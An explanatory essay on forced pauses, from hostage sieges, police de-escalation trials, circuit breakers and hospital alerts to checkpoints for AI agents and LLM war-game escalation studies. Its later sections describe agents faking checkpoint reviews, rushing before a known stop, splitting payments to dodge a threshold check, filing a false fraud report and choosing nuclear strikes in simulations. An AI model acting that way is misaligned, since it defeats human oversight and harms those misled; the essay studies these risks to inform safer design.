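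The police start by containing the scene. They move the neighbours out, close the street and post officers where the father can't get past them. Because he can't get away, the police can wait. But the cordon doesn't stop him from hurting his daughter, and he can end the wait at any time. The enforced pause applies only to the police, whose tactical team normally needs the commander's order before it goes in.

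A negotiator then contacts the father, usually by phone. The FBI's model for this conversation is the Behavioral Change Stairway. Time's *How does hostage negotiation get people to change their minds?* lists its five steps as active listening, empathy, rapport, influence and behavioural change. To listen actively, the negotiator asks open questions, repeats the father's last few words and names what he seems to feel, such as fear of losing the girl. The negotiator learns what set off the crisis and shows the father that someone understands it. Empathy means grasping how the father feels, and rapport begins when he starts to trust the negotiator. The negotiator waits until then to suggest what he might do, perhaps starting with something small, like putting the gun in another room.

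When hostage takers want something specific, such as money or a plane, negotiators avoid a flat refusal. They ask for details, break a big demand into smaller ones and ask for something in return, such as a hostage in exchange for food. Police forces usually keep the negotiator and the commander separate, partly so that the negotiator can truthfully say that someone else has to decide and that it will take a while.

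Time helps the police in other ways. Anxiety tends to fall, and most people begin to think more clearly. Officers find out who is inside and what weapons they have. Hostages get more chances to escape, and the hostage taker may come to expect less.

Long waits also wear down the police. Tired or bored officers make mistakes and may become more willing to take risks to end the standoff. In 1993 the FBI surrounded the Branch Davidians, a religious group near Waco, Texas, for 51 days. Officials worried that the tactical team would soon have to leave for rest and retraining. They decided to force the group out with tear gas. The buildings caught fire, and more than 70 people died.

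Negotiators disagree about how much time the stairway needs. *Traditional Crisis Negotiation Models*, from CREST, a British centre for security research, questions the rule that each step must be complete before the next can start. Over decades of hostage, terrorist and suicide negotiations, two of the practitioners behind the article had sometimes been able to influence people sooner than the model allows. A study of the timing was still in preparation when the article came out, so the order of the steps rests mostly on experience.

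### Why siege records can't settle the question

*Crisis Negotiations for the First Responder*, in the trade magazine Law Officer, says that over 90% of hostage and barricade incidents are resolved through communication, but gives its source only as "statistics". The FBI has better records in its Hostage and Barricade Database System. Neller and Healy (2021) analysed 7,216 incidents from 35 years of these records in *Situational Predictors of Negotiation and Violence in Hostage and Barricade Incidents*. They write that most crisis incidents end fairly quickly through negotiation, with nobody harmed. They also built one scoring tool to predict a negotiated ending or surrender and another to predict violence after the incident has begun. Both worked acceptably on incidents not used to build them.

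These tools can help a commander predict which sieges will end well, but they can't show that waiting causes the good outcomes. The database covers incidents in which police negotiated, so it has no similar incidents in which they went in without negotiating for comparison. Police agencies also choose whether to report, and Neller and Healy expect many omissions and coding errors.

Even with perfect records, comparing short and long sieges would be misleading, because police don't choose at random when to wait, and a siege only becomes long if nothing forces them to end it early. Suppose that in 20 of 100 sieges the hostage taker is violent from the start, the police go in within an hour, and someone dies in 10. In the other 80, the hostage taker is calmer, the police talk all night, and someone dies in 4. Someone died in 50% of the short sieges and 5% of the long ones, but the same people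 might have died whatever the police did.

The bias can also make waiting look less effective than it is. Someone who half wants to give up may do so in the first hour, so the long sieges would include more of the stubborn cases. To measure the effect of waiting properly, police would have to choose at random between talking and attacking, which no police chief would agree to.

### Teaching officers to slow down

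However, researchers can randomise when patrol officers learn to slow down. A common course is Integrating Communications, Assessment, and Tactics (ICAT), which the Police Executive Research Forum, an American policing organisation, developed in 2016. It is mainly for encounters with people who are behaving erratically and don't have a gun. *Integrating Communications, Assessment, and Tactics (ICAT) De-escalation Training*, a profile on the US Justice Department's programme-rating site CrimeSolutions, describes two of its tactics. In a "tactical pause", officers stop to make or revise a plan if it is safe to do so. A "reactionary gap" is a distance that gives an officer time to respond. For example, an officer who stands well back from a man with a knife can keep talking to him in a situation where an officer at arm's length might have to shoot.

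*Examining the Impact of Integrating Communications, Assessment, and Tactics (ICAT) De-escalation Training* (Engel, Corsaro and colleagues, 2020) tested the course in Louisville, Kentucky, where 1,049 officers took it between February and November 2019. The researchers put the city's nine patrol divisions into three groups and randomly chose the order in which the groups trained. They could then compare a group that had finished training with one still waiting for it over the same months.

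After the training, officers used force against 28% fewer people. They had used it against 458 people in 2018, so a 28% fall would mean roughly 130 fewer a year. Injuries fell by 26% among members of the public and 36% among officers. These counts include minor injuries, and about half of the public's injuries needed no medical attention. The fall among officers is still important because critics of de-escalation had warned that slower responses would get police hurt.

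The trial had only three groups, which could be trained in just six possible orders, so the statistical significance of the results depends heavily on assumptions about how force varies between divisions and months. Louisville also restricted traffic stops in August 2019, halfway through the training, which could have reduced force more in some divisions than in others.

The same research team repeated the trial in Indianapolis, with 1,563 officers and a shorter course that left out the practice scenarios. *Evaluation of Integrating Communications, Assessment, and Tactics (ICAT) Training* (2025) reported that officers used force against 19.6% fewer people in the first year and 18.3% fewer over eighteen months. Injuries to the people facing force also fell, but injuries to officers did not change significantly.

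Arrests in Indianapolis also fell, by 15.3%, which gave officers fewer chances to use force. Force per arrest fell by only about 5% (0.804 / 0.847 = 0.95), so Engel and colleagues give a range of 5% to 19.6% for the effect of the training. The right figure depends on why arrests fell. If trained officers settled more encounters without an arrest, the whole drop in force can be credited to the training. The department was also short of staff, and if that is why arrests fell, the lower figure is closer.

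### Why the trials disagree

*Reassessing Police De-escalation Training* (Engel and Cherkauskas, 2026) found eight studies rigorous enough to show whether training changes what officers do on the street. Engel led three of them, in Louisville, Indianapolis and Cincinnati.

| Place | Course | Officers | Use of force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | Situational Decision-making | 2,070 | 23% less |
| Indianapolis | ICAT, shortened | 1,563 | 20% less, or as little as 5% |
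| Louisville | ICAT | 1,049 | 28% less |
| Cincinnati | Local course based on ICAT | 893 | No reduction |
| Fayetteville and Tucson | Tact, Tactics and Trust | 451 | No reduction |
| Camden County | ICAT | 432 | 40% less than in other departments |
| Virginia Beach | Basic Skills of Influence | 294 | No reduction |
| Tempe | PATROL | 216 | No overall reduction, but 58% fewer people injured |

The three largest studies all found a reduction, so some of the others may have been too small to detect one. Officers use force so rarely that a trial of 216 officers could easily miss a 20% reduction. Small sample size fits the Cincinnati result less well. Engel and Cherkauskas suggest that spreading the course there over a long period may have diluted its effect. The Camden figure is also weaker than it looks, because an analysis of individual officers found no significant effect on serious force.

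In the Virginia Beach trial, reported in *Police de-escalation training and its effects on communication* (2026), McLean, Bussey and colleagues had observers rate body-camera footage. Trained officers communicated better but did not use less force. The researchers conclude that good communication and low use of force are less closely linked than the designers of such courses assume. With 294 officers, the trial may have missed a modest effect on force, but its result is a reason not to credit every success to better listening.

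Chicago's course taught officers to separate what they had seen from what they had assumed, and to ask themselves, "What else could I be missing?" *A Cognitive View of Policing* (Dube, MacArthur and Shah, 2023) describes an officer who meets a large man shouting in a dark alley and sees something glint in the man's hand. The officer may assume it is a weapon and draw a gun, though it could be a phone.

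In tests four months later, trained officers came up with more explanations for people's behaviour and adapted more readily when the situation changed. On the street, they used non-lethal force 23% less and made 23% fewer discretionary arrests, for offences like disorderly conduct. Their overall activity did not drop, and they took fewer days off for injuries. The effects seem to have faded within the year, but the later estimates are too imprecise to show when. There were too few cases of lethal force in the trial to measure an effect on lethal force.

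All these courses teach a pause that an officer can skip. In Indianapolis, officers were more likely to report using the training often if they thought their colleagues and supervisors supported it, but only about 32% thought their colleagues supported it. Attempts at de-escalation also fail fairly often. Engel and Cherkauskas cite a study of more than 1,300 force reports from Oklahoma City. In nearly 90% of those cases, supervisors recorded some attempt at de-escalation before officers used force.

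### Waiting alone with an unfair offer

The ultimatum game is a much smaller version of the same problem, without a negotiator. A ten-minute delay made Grimm and Mengel's responders much more willing to accept low offers, but a day's wait in the larger experiment by Oechssler and colleagues changed little unless people were playing for large lottery prizes. Time pressure seems to have the opposite effect. Bieleke, Gollwitzer and colleagues (2017) cite an experiment in which people who had to decide quickly accepted fewer unfair offers.

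Overnight, 9 responders in the cash game switched from rejecting the unfair split to accepting it and 6 switched the other way, so the net change was small. About as many responders switched in the lottery game, which had larger prizes, but most of them moved towards accepting (11, compared with 3 towards rejecting).

Fading anger doesn't explain this difference well. In Oechssler and colleagues' study, people in the two games reported similar anger at the final decision. Nine of the 11 who changed their minds in the lottery game said something like two tickets were better than none. People in that game apparently had more to gain from reconsidering. A hostage taker who expects to die whatever happens has little to gain, so part of a negotiator's work is to give him a believable way out.

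Calming down can also put a person at a disadvantage. In Grimm and Mengel's game with a delay, a proposer who offered 1 euro kept the other 9 about two times out of three, averaging 6 euros, while an even split paid at most 5. Without the delay, the even split paid best because responders punished low offers. Few people will object if a hostage taker gets a poor deal, but in an ordinary dispute a cooling-off period may favour whoever made the unfair offer.

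### When people are already dying

At Columbine High School in Colorado in April 1999, the first officers surrounded the building and waited for a tactical team, as police doctrine then required. The first team entered about 45 minutes after the shooting began. Two students killed 13 people and then themselves. One victim, the teacher Dave Sanders, bled to death hours after being shot, before paramedics could reach him. American police have since trained the first officers on the scene to go in at once when someone is shooting people.

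In May 2022 a gunman entered Robb Elementary School in Uvalde, Texas. Officers reached the classrooms within minutes, came under fire and fell back. The school district's police chief treated the gunman as a barricaded subject. Police looked for keys, waited for equipment and tried to talk to him, but he didn't answer. Meanwhile, children were calling the emergency line from inside. Police killed him 77 minutes after the first officers arrived. Nineteen children and two teachers died. In its 2024 review, the US Justice Department said the most significant failure was not recognising an active shooting. A Texas House committee thought it plausible that some victims would have survived if they had been rescued faster.

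The choice in both schools comes down to a comparison. Let A be the number of deaths to expect if the police go in now, L the number if they go in or reach a surrender after t hours, and h the number of deaths per hour in the meantime. Waiting is better only if

ht + L < A

With the barricaded father, h may be close to zero, and talking can make L much smaller than A. In Uvalde, h was high even during the quiet periods because wounded people were bleeding, although the lack of gunfire made the scene look like a siege.

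American police organisations make this exception in their guidance on everyday use of force. The consensus policy that Engel and Cherkauskas quote asks officers to give people a reasonable time to obey before using force, unless the pause would endanger someone.

### Which part of the pause does the work?

The restriction on the police probably prevents some deaths by itself. A tactical team that has to wait for an order can't start a gunfight in the first hour, even if the hostage taker never calms down. Similarly, in ordinary policing, Engel and Cherkauskas report that departments with stricter rules use less force, and that departments that require officers to file a report whenever they point a gun have fewer shootings. These are mostly correlations, though, and stricter departments may differ in other ways.

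What happens during a delay seems to affect a hostage-taker more than how long it lasts. The bargaining experiments show that time alone can soften people, but the larger one found a clear effect only when people had a good reason to reconsider. The best evidence that further thinking matters comes from Chicago, where researchers measured a change in how officers thought as well as in how much force they used. In a siege, the negotiator supplies new information and a reason to think again, so the conversation is the most likely cause of any change of mind, but nobody has tested its effect separately from that of the delay. A break that cuts off a distressed chatbot user would impose a delay without the conversation.

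## What have forced stops done in automated markets and in hospitals?

Trading programs do much of the buying and selling on modern exchanges. They don't get angry, but exchanges still force them to stop with circuit breakers, rules that halt trading automatically when prices move too far. Hospitals force stops on people who are busy rather than angry. Prescribing software interrupts a doctor who orders two drugs that are unsafe together, and surgical teams stop to go through a checklist before the first cut. Circuit breakers and these hospital checks have been in use for much longer than checkpoints in AI agents.

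### Five seconds in the Flash Crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by about 5% in five minutes and recovered almost as quickly, with no news to explain either move. The SEC and the CFTC, which regulate share and futures trading, released their joint findings that September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010). *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the regulators' account at length.

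At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 share index. The program aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded across the market in the previous minute, regardless of price. Other programs bought these contracts and soon tried to resell them. This increased the number traded, so the fund's program sold faster. In one 14-second stretch, the fastest programs bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings, according to MacKenzie's *The Five-Second Pause*.

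By 2:45:28, the remaining buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 E-mini contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software then halted E-mini trading for five seconds. Terrence Duffy, the executive chairman of the exchange's parent company, told Congress that the contract reopened at 1056.75 points and rose more than 40 points in the next three minutes (*Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy*, 2010).

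The software was checking for chains of stop orders, which are instructions to sell automatically once the price falls to a set level. In the part of the chain that Duffy described, an order to sell 150 contracts at 1062 moved the price down to 1058.25, which set off another order for 150 contracts and took the price to 1056. The software halts trading if such orders would move the price by more than a set amount, which was 6 points for the E-mini. During the halt, traders can enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades take place. Trading then reopens with an auction that uses the collected orders to set a starting price.

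Kirilenko and colleagues found that the fastest traders' programs responded to price changes the same way in the crash as on the three previous days, so the halt had no unusual behavior by these programs to correct. The market was short of buyers. The firms that normally buy from one trader and sell to another never held more than 6,000 contracts between them, far fewer than the fund was selling. The halt gave new buy orders time to arrive and stopped each sale from setting off the next. Five seconds was also long enough for people to notice a bargain and step in, since MacKenzie puts the fastest human reaction at about 140 milliseconds. A program that ran the same calculation after the halt could still act differently, because the orders it was responding to had changed.

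The halt may not explain the whole recovery, although the timing suggests it does. Duffy pointed out that shares, which had no such mechanism, kept falling while the E-mini recovered. But he was defending his own exchange, and his account also mentions that several firms bought at the low, apparently just before the halt took effect.

Stops in the share market may have made the price falls worse. Many firms had programmed their systems to shut down after unusually large price moves, and staff at other firms pressed stop buttons because they suspected faulty data or a disaster they hadn't heard about. Each firm had good reason to be careful, but together their stops left the market without the buyers it needed. Over 20,000 trades went through at prices 60% or more away from those of a few minutes earlier. Shares in the consultancy Accenture fell from about $40 to one cent. The New York Stock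 Exchange also slowed its trading, which sent orders to exchanges with fewer buyers and, in Duffy's view, deepened the falls in some shares.

### China's four-day circuit breaker

On 1 January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker for its whole stock market. Trading stopped for 15 minutes if the CSI 300 index of large companies moved 5% from the previous day's close, and for the rest of the day if it moved 7%.

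The market crashed on the first trading day, 4 January. Jian, Zhu and colleagues report in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers* that the index hit the 5% trigger at 1:12 p.m. and the 7% trigger at 1:33, about six minutes after trading resumed. They also report that on 7 January it hit the first trigger at 9:42 a.m. and the second at 9:58, about a minute after trading resumed. The market was open for less than 15 minutes that day, and the regulator suspended the breaker that night.

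A halt can cause a rush to trade before it begins, which economists call the magnet effect. Suppose a trader needs to sell soon. Selling in a hurry costs her an amount c, compared with selling gradually. If the market closes before she has sold, she expects to lose L while she is stuck. If p is her estimate of the chance that it closes first, she should rush when

pL > c

With c at 1% of her holding and L at 5%, she rushes to sell once p passes 20%. When the index is down 3%, she may think an early close unlikely and wait. When it is down 6%, she may put p at 50% and sell. Thousands of other traders make the same calculation, and even without panic, their sales push the index towards the trigger, which raises p for everyone.

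The sum also suggests why the five-second halt in Chicago was unlikely to cause a rush. Traders lose very little by being stuck for five seconds, so L is tiny, and they would have had trouble predicting a halt that depended on other people's stop orders. In China, every trader knew the triggers, and the second trigger could lock them in overnight. The first halt gave them 15 minutes to consider that risk. The triggers were also only two percentage points apart, and analysts quoted in Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016) said they were too low and too close together.

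The US market-wide breaker has wider gaps between its thresholds. It halts trading for 15 minutes at a fall of 7%, for another 15 at 13%, and for the rest of the day at 20%. It halted trading on four days in March 2020, as the coronavirus spread. Exchanges, a brokers' regulator and advisers from large trading firms reviewed those days in the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) and concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm. The table compares the timeline of these halts with the Chinese one.

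| Day | First halt | After trading resumed |
|---|---|---|
| China, 4 January 2016 | 5% down | Fell to 7% in about six minutes and closed for the day |
| China, 7 January 2016 | 5% down | Fell to 7% in about a minute and closed for the day |
| US, 9 March 2020 | 7% down | Recovered to 5.5% down, ended 7.6% down |
| US, 12 March 2020 | 7% down | Recovered a little, ended 9.5% down |
| US, 16 March 2020 | 7% down | Opened lower, recovered, then ended 12% down |
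| US, 18 March 2020 | 7% down | Fell further, then ended 5.2% down |

On three of the four US days, shares closed lower than when the halt began, so the halts can have calmed the market only in the sense that shares fell less wildly. But no US halt led straight to the next trigger. The comparison can't isolate the effect of the wider gaps, because the countries, the years and the causes of the selling all differed.

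### Did the Chinese breaker cause the crash?

China's securities regulator said the circuit breaker was not the main reason for the slump but had done more harm than good. According to Shine's *Regulator dumps circuit breaker*, the regulator named the magnet effect as the problem.

Jian and colleagues tested for the effect with second-by-second prices of index futures. As the index fell towards a trigger, sudden price jumps became more likely. In a comparison period without a breaker, when the index also fell far enough to have triggered one, being close to the trigger level made no significant difference. Near the triggers, traders tried to trade more, but the supply of orders to trade against did not grow, which fits the idea of a rush. Yet the overall chance of a falling price and ordinary volatility stayed about the same, so two of the three signs they looked for were missing. Chen, Petukhov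 and colleagues (2024) do find, in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, that volatility rises as a market approaches its breaker, both in a mathematical model and in data. Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* that the Chinese halts failed to stabilise the market and added to volatility.

However, not every analysis of intraday prices from those four days finds a magnet effect. Traders also had another reason to sell. A ban on sales by shareholders with more than 5% of a company was about to end, and some analysts expected them to sell over 1 trillion yuan of shares, according to Monash Lens' *Just another bad day in the office for China's lonely stock traders* (2017). Jian and colleagues say that no major economic news arrived while the breaker was in force, but traders already knew about the ban. With only two crashes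 in four days, it is hard to tell how much of the selling came from fear of the halt and how much from fear of those sales.

Evidence from other markets is also mixed. Many exchanges limit how far a share's price can move in a day, and *Statistical Properties and Pre-hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits* (2015) reports no consensus on whether these limits pull prices toward them, known as a magnet effect, or calm them. A study of 439 Taiwanese shares found a magnet effect for both rises and falls, while a study of US Treasury bond futures found that prices tended to reverse near the limit. A magnet effect probably made China's crashes worse, but it may not have started them.

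### An alert that doctors could hardly skip

Warfarin stops blood from clotting, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole can strengthen its effect enough to cause dangerous bleeding, so doctors should rarely prescribe them together. In a trial published in 2010 in the *Archives of Internal Medicine*, Strom and colleagues tested whether software could prevent doctors from prescribing this combination.

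Researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two academic hospitals in Philadelphia to receive either a nearly "hard stop" alert in the prescribing software or the hospitals' standard practice, a warning from a pharmacist. PSNet's *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (2016) describes the alert as essentially preventing a drug combination. Clinicians did not reorder the drug within ten minutes after 111 of 194 hard-stop alerts (57%), compared with 20 of 148 cases under standard practice (14%). This is a large effect for a binding check, and it was measured against a warning from a person rather than an automated pop-up.

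About six months in, the university's ethics board stopped the trial because four patients in the hard-stop group had received a drug late, two the antibiotic and two warfarin. The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. These were rare cases in which patients needed both drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Computer-Assisted Decisions Can Sometimes Cause Problems For Prescribing*. None of the four came to harm, according to Penn Medicine, the university's health system.

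If clinicians with the hard stop had responded as the others did, they would have dropped about 26 orders instead of 111. The alert therefore changed roughly 85 orders and caused four known delays, or about one delay for every 21 changes. Whether the benefit outweighed the delays depends on how many of the 85 patients would otherwise have bled badly. The trial was too small to measure that, so the board had to weigh the known delays against an unknown number of prevented bleeds.

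Requiring a click is much less effective than blocking the action. A companion trial tested an alert about warfarin and common painkillers (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010, *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*). Clinicians had to respond to the alert before continuing, while a comparison group saw an ordinary commercial alert. Both groups took the desired action about a quarter of the time.

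Clinicians override most alerts they can skip. A 2020 review by Poly and colleagues found average override rates from 46% to 96%, and a 2024 meta-analysis by Felisberto and colleagues put the average for drug-interaction alerts at about 90%. Many overrides are correct because the doctor has information the software lacks, for example that the patient has taken both drugs safely for years. In the studies Poly and colleagues reviewed, the share of overrides that experts judged appropriate ranged from 29% to 100%. But Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues warn in *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* (2015) that too many alerts can lead doctors to override the important ones too.

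Even so, skippable alerts do some good. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, found that almost all reported better prescribing. Even with a 90% override rate, a doctor who changes one order in ten prescribes more safely than one who sees no alert. But at one hospital mentioned in the review, surgical infections rose after an alert was introduced to get heart surgeons to stop preventive antibiotics sooner. Clinicians may have followed that alert when they should have ignored it.

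### Did surgeons really do the checklist?

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist forces the whole team to stop three times: before anaesthesia, before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the operating room. Team members confirm aloud who the patient is, what the operation is, and whether the patient has had antibiotics. In 2009, Haynes and colleagues compared nearly 4,000 patients treated before their hospitals adopted the checklist with nearly 4,000 treated after, at eight hospitals in eight countries. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients, and major complications from 11% to 7%.

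Many health systems, including Ontario's, made the checklist compulsory. In 2014, Urbach and colleagues compared the three months before and after its introduction at 101 Ontario hospitals, covering more than 200,000 operations. The 30-day death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant. Plausible effects on the odds of death ranged from a 20% fall to a 3% rise, which rules out anything like the halving that Haynes and colleagues saw.

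The patient-safety researcher Lucian Leape argued in an accompanying editorial that Ontario's surgical teams had probably not really used the checklist. Hospitals reported very high compliance, but they had little help training teams, and the government's demand for compliance figures gave staff a reason to tick boxes without doing the checks. Such records can overstate compliance. Levy and colleagues (2012) watched 142 children's operations at a Texas hospital whose records showed 100% completion of the checks before the first cut. No team carried out all 13 checks, and the average was four.

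But Leape's explanation could be used to explain away almost any disappointing result for the checklist unless someone measures what teams do. The early trial also had weaknesses: there were no comparison hospitals, the staff knew that researchers were watching, and a hospital that volunteers for such a trial may be improving in other ways.

A study at a Dutch university hospital (Van Klei et al., 2012) seemed to support Leape. After adjustment for patients' risks, the odds of death were less than half as high when teams completed the whole checklist, but no lower when they completed only part of it. But teams are most likely to skip items in emergencies, when patients are also most likely to die, and statistical adjustment may not remove all of that difference in risk.

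A Norwegian trial by Haugen and colleagues (2015) gives better evidence. They introduced the checklist to surgical departments at two hospitals in random order, the same design used in the Louisville trial of police training. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5% of operations, but the fall in deaths was not statistically significant overall. The checklist probably does prevent complications when teams carry it out, but making it compulsory doesn't ensure that they do. The stop also gives teams information, such as that nobody has given the antibiotics.

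### What to expect from checkpoints for AI agents

A checkpoint should come just before a step that is hard to undo, as the surgical stop comes before the first cut, and it should last long enough for useful information to arrive. For the purchasing agent about to file a false fraud report, this might be the few seconds it takes to fetch the courier's tracking record. The delays for four patients in Philadelphia also suggest that a binding check needs a quick override for the rare action that looks wrong but is right, preferably with a reviewer who can approve it within minutes.

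False alarms should limit the usefulness of even an accurate check. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful, and a check catches 9 of the 10 but also flags 5% of the harmless ones. It raises about 59 warnings (9 + 0.05 × 990), and only about 15% of them are correct. If the check is advisory, whoever reads the warnings will soon learn that most are wrong and may start to ignore them, as doctors do. If it is binding, it delays about 50 harmless actions to stop 9 harmful ones. The same problem arises when developers ask people to approve an agent's risky steps. A check that covers only the most dangerous actions should therefore work better than one that covers everything, as long as the agent can't do the same damage through actions the check doesn't cover.

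An agent can rush to act before a stop only if something in its context indicates that the stop is coming. If its instructions say that the company will freeze all refund claims at five o'clock, the agent may decide that filing at ten to five is the best way to finish the task. Leaving the stop out of the instructions removes that reason at first, but once the software has blocked the agent, the refusal is in its context and the agent may try to act before the next stop. A check on every fraud report, whenever the agent files it, removes any reason to hurry. But an agent could avoid a check that applies only above a certain sum by splitting one large payment into several small ones.

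Agents can also pass a checkpoint without doing the review. An agent asked whether it has reviewed the evidence can write "yes" without having opened the tracking record, and the log will show a completed check. It is harder to pass with an empty answer when the software requires the record itself and compares it with the accusation. Developers who want to know whether a checkpoint works should count the false reports that reach the payment company, because a log of completed checks can look as perfect as the Texas hospital's even when agents skip the review.

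## Does making an AI agent wait or think before acting reduce escalation?

Researchers who test pauses on AI agents mostly test thinking rather than waiting, by making a model write something before it acts. Some of them choose what it writes about. Much of this work uses simulated wars, where researchers can score every move for hostility without putting anyone at risk.

### A war game with thinking built in

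Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, built a war game that other researchers later reused. Eight AI agents, all using the same language model, each run an invented country. On each of 14 simulated days, the agents choose from 27 actions, and another model summarises the consequences in the next day's prompt. Each action has a score, from −2 for a peaceful step such as opening negotiations to 60 for a nuclear strike. Waiting scores 0, a military build-up 4, trade restrictions 12 and an invasion 28. A country's daily score is the sum of its actions' scores.

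All five models tested, which were from 2023, escalated at first, even in the version with no conflict at the start, and none de-escalated significantly over the two weeks. In that version, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from about 10 on the first day to 26 on the last.

The prompt told every agent to write its private thoughts about its situation, in under 250 words, before listing its actions. No agent played without this step, so we can't tell from the game whether it helped, but it clearly didn't prevent escalation. In one game, GPT-3.5 used it to argue for a nuclear attack on a rival that had just acquired nuclear weapons. GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without safety training, sometimes wrote nothing useful. It wrote "blahblah blahblah blah" before one set of actions and copied out the instruction before another, and it was still able to act both times.

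### Changing what the agent thinks about

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) reran the version without an initial conflict using Mistral-7B, a small model with relatively little safety training. They played ten games in each condition.

Two conditions used reflection prompts that asked the agents for private thoughts. The "planning" prompt asked how to balance the country's objectives against the risk of provoking others, and the "de-escalation" prompt asked about de-escalation strategies that would reduce risk. In another condition, the agents got about 50 words of advice from research on conflict, such as a reminder that adversaries may misread military actions. The last two conditions only lowered the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is.

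| Change | Mean escalation score | Compared with no change |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | – |
| 50 words of advice | About 5.9 | 8% lower |
| Planning reflection | 4.61 | 28% lower |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% lower |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% lower |
| De-escalation reflection | 2.76 | 57% lower |

The de-escalation prompt also cut violent actions by more than 80%. Without it, the agents launched about six nuclear strikes over the ten games (0.08 per country per game), and with it they launched none. They still escalated as the days went by, but less. On the last day, their average score was 6.5, compared with 11.1 without the prompt.

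The drop in escalation probably came mostly from the topic the agents were told to write about, rather than from the pause. The new instructions repeat the one in Rivera and colleagues' game almost word for word, including the 250-word limit, but replace "your situation" with a new subject. If Elbaum and Panter kept the original instruction in their baseline, as seems likely, the agents in all three conditions stopped to write about the same amount. The score was 6.37 when agents wrote about their situation, 4.61 when they wrote about balancing objectives and risks, and 2.76 when they wrote about de-escalation.

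An instruction to write about de-escalation is also a fairly strong hint about what the user wants. A plain order to de-escalate, without the writing task, might have worked as well, but the study didn't test one. The closest thing it tested was the 50 words of advice, which had little effect, but that advice was mostly about how adversaries read military signals.

Their game doesn't measure whether the countries achieved their goals, either, so an agent that concedes everything to an aggressive neighbour would get an excellent score. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, but ten games per condition with one small model is little evidence for that conclusion.

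### Less randomness, with no pause at all

Lowering the temperature did nearly as well as the better reflection prompt, though it gives the model no extra time and nothing new to read. If pᵢ is the probability of option i at temperature 1, its probability at temperature T is

pᵢ(T) = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

The sum runs over all the options. Suppose the purchasing agent has only two, a false fraud report with a probability of 20% and a polite claim with 80%. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of the false report becomes 0.2² / (0.2² + 0.8²), or about 6%. But if the agent had favoured the false report at 60%, the same change would raise it to about 69%. (Real models apply the formula to each piece of text rather than to whole actions, so these figures are only a rough guide.)

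Low temperature therefore makes harmful actions rarer if the model was already unlikely to choose them, and more common if they were its most likely choice. In Mistral's games the worst actions were rare, so low temperature helped. It would not help an agent whose context had already made the fraud report its most likely action.

### Stronger models that reflected every turn

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three much stronger models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On every turn, each model had to assess the situation, the opponent's honesty and its own forecasting skill, and then predict the opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. It also had to explain how the action fitted the forecast. Altogether the models wrote about 780,000 words.

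The options ranged from complete surrender, which Payne valued at −95, to all-out nuclear war, valued at 1,000. The models didn't see these values. No model ever chose any of the eight options with negative values, not even a minimal concession. The mildest action any model took was a return to the starting line, worth 0, which made up 6.9% of choices. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games.

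The models often described the danger as they escalated. In one game, Claude wrote that both sides were in "an extremely dangerous escalatory spiral" and then chose an expanded nuclear campaign. In another, it described a similar spiral and de-escalated. So even sensible reflection didn't reliably restrain the model. Models also sometimes fail to act on their stated judgement outside war games.

This doesn't prove that reflection is useless, because every model reflected in every game and might have escalated even more without it. The rules also rewarded escalation. On each turn, the side that took the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a lead of five points won the game. Conceding gave the opponent territory and gained little in return, so a model that thought carefully about how to win would have had good reason not to concede.

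The results of the two war games may therefore conflict less than they seem to. Elbaum and Panter's best prompt steered the model towards thinking about de-escalation, in a game that nobody could win. Payne's models thought about the opponent's credibility and their own position, in a game that punished restraint. In both, the agents acted roughly in line with the question they had to think about. A company that makes its purchasing agent think about how to recover the money should probably expect it to put more pressure on the seller. Asking the agent whether the photographs show the lamps is more likely to prevent the false report.

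### What happened near a deadline

GPT-5.2 was the most restrained of the models Payne tested until it faced a deadline. Its median highest action per game rose from 175 (nuclear posturing) in games without a deadline to 900 (beyond a threat of strategic nuclear strikes) in games with one. Against other models, it lost every game without a deadline and won 75% of those with one.

In one of the deadline games, GPT-5.2 was mostly restrained for 18 turns and then ordered multiple nuclear strikes on the nineteenth, just before time ran out. It did this even though it had written six turns earlier that time pressure might bias its assessments towards the worst case.

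However, the games with deadlines also had different stories from the games without them. The deadline games included a fear of a nuclear first strike and a fight for a regime's survival, while the others included a test of an alliance and a shift in power between the two countries. Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the time limit from the rest of the story. The models also didn't all respond in the same way, and Claude's median peak stayed around 850 in both kinds of game. A cleaner test would use the same story twice and change only the sentence about the deadline.

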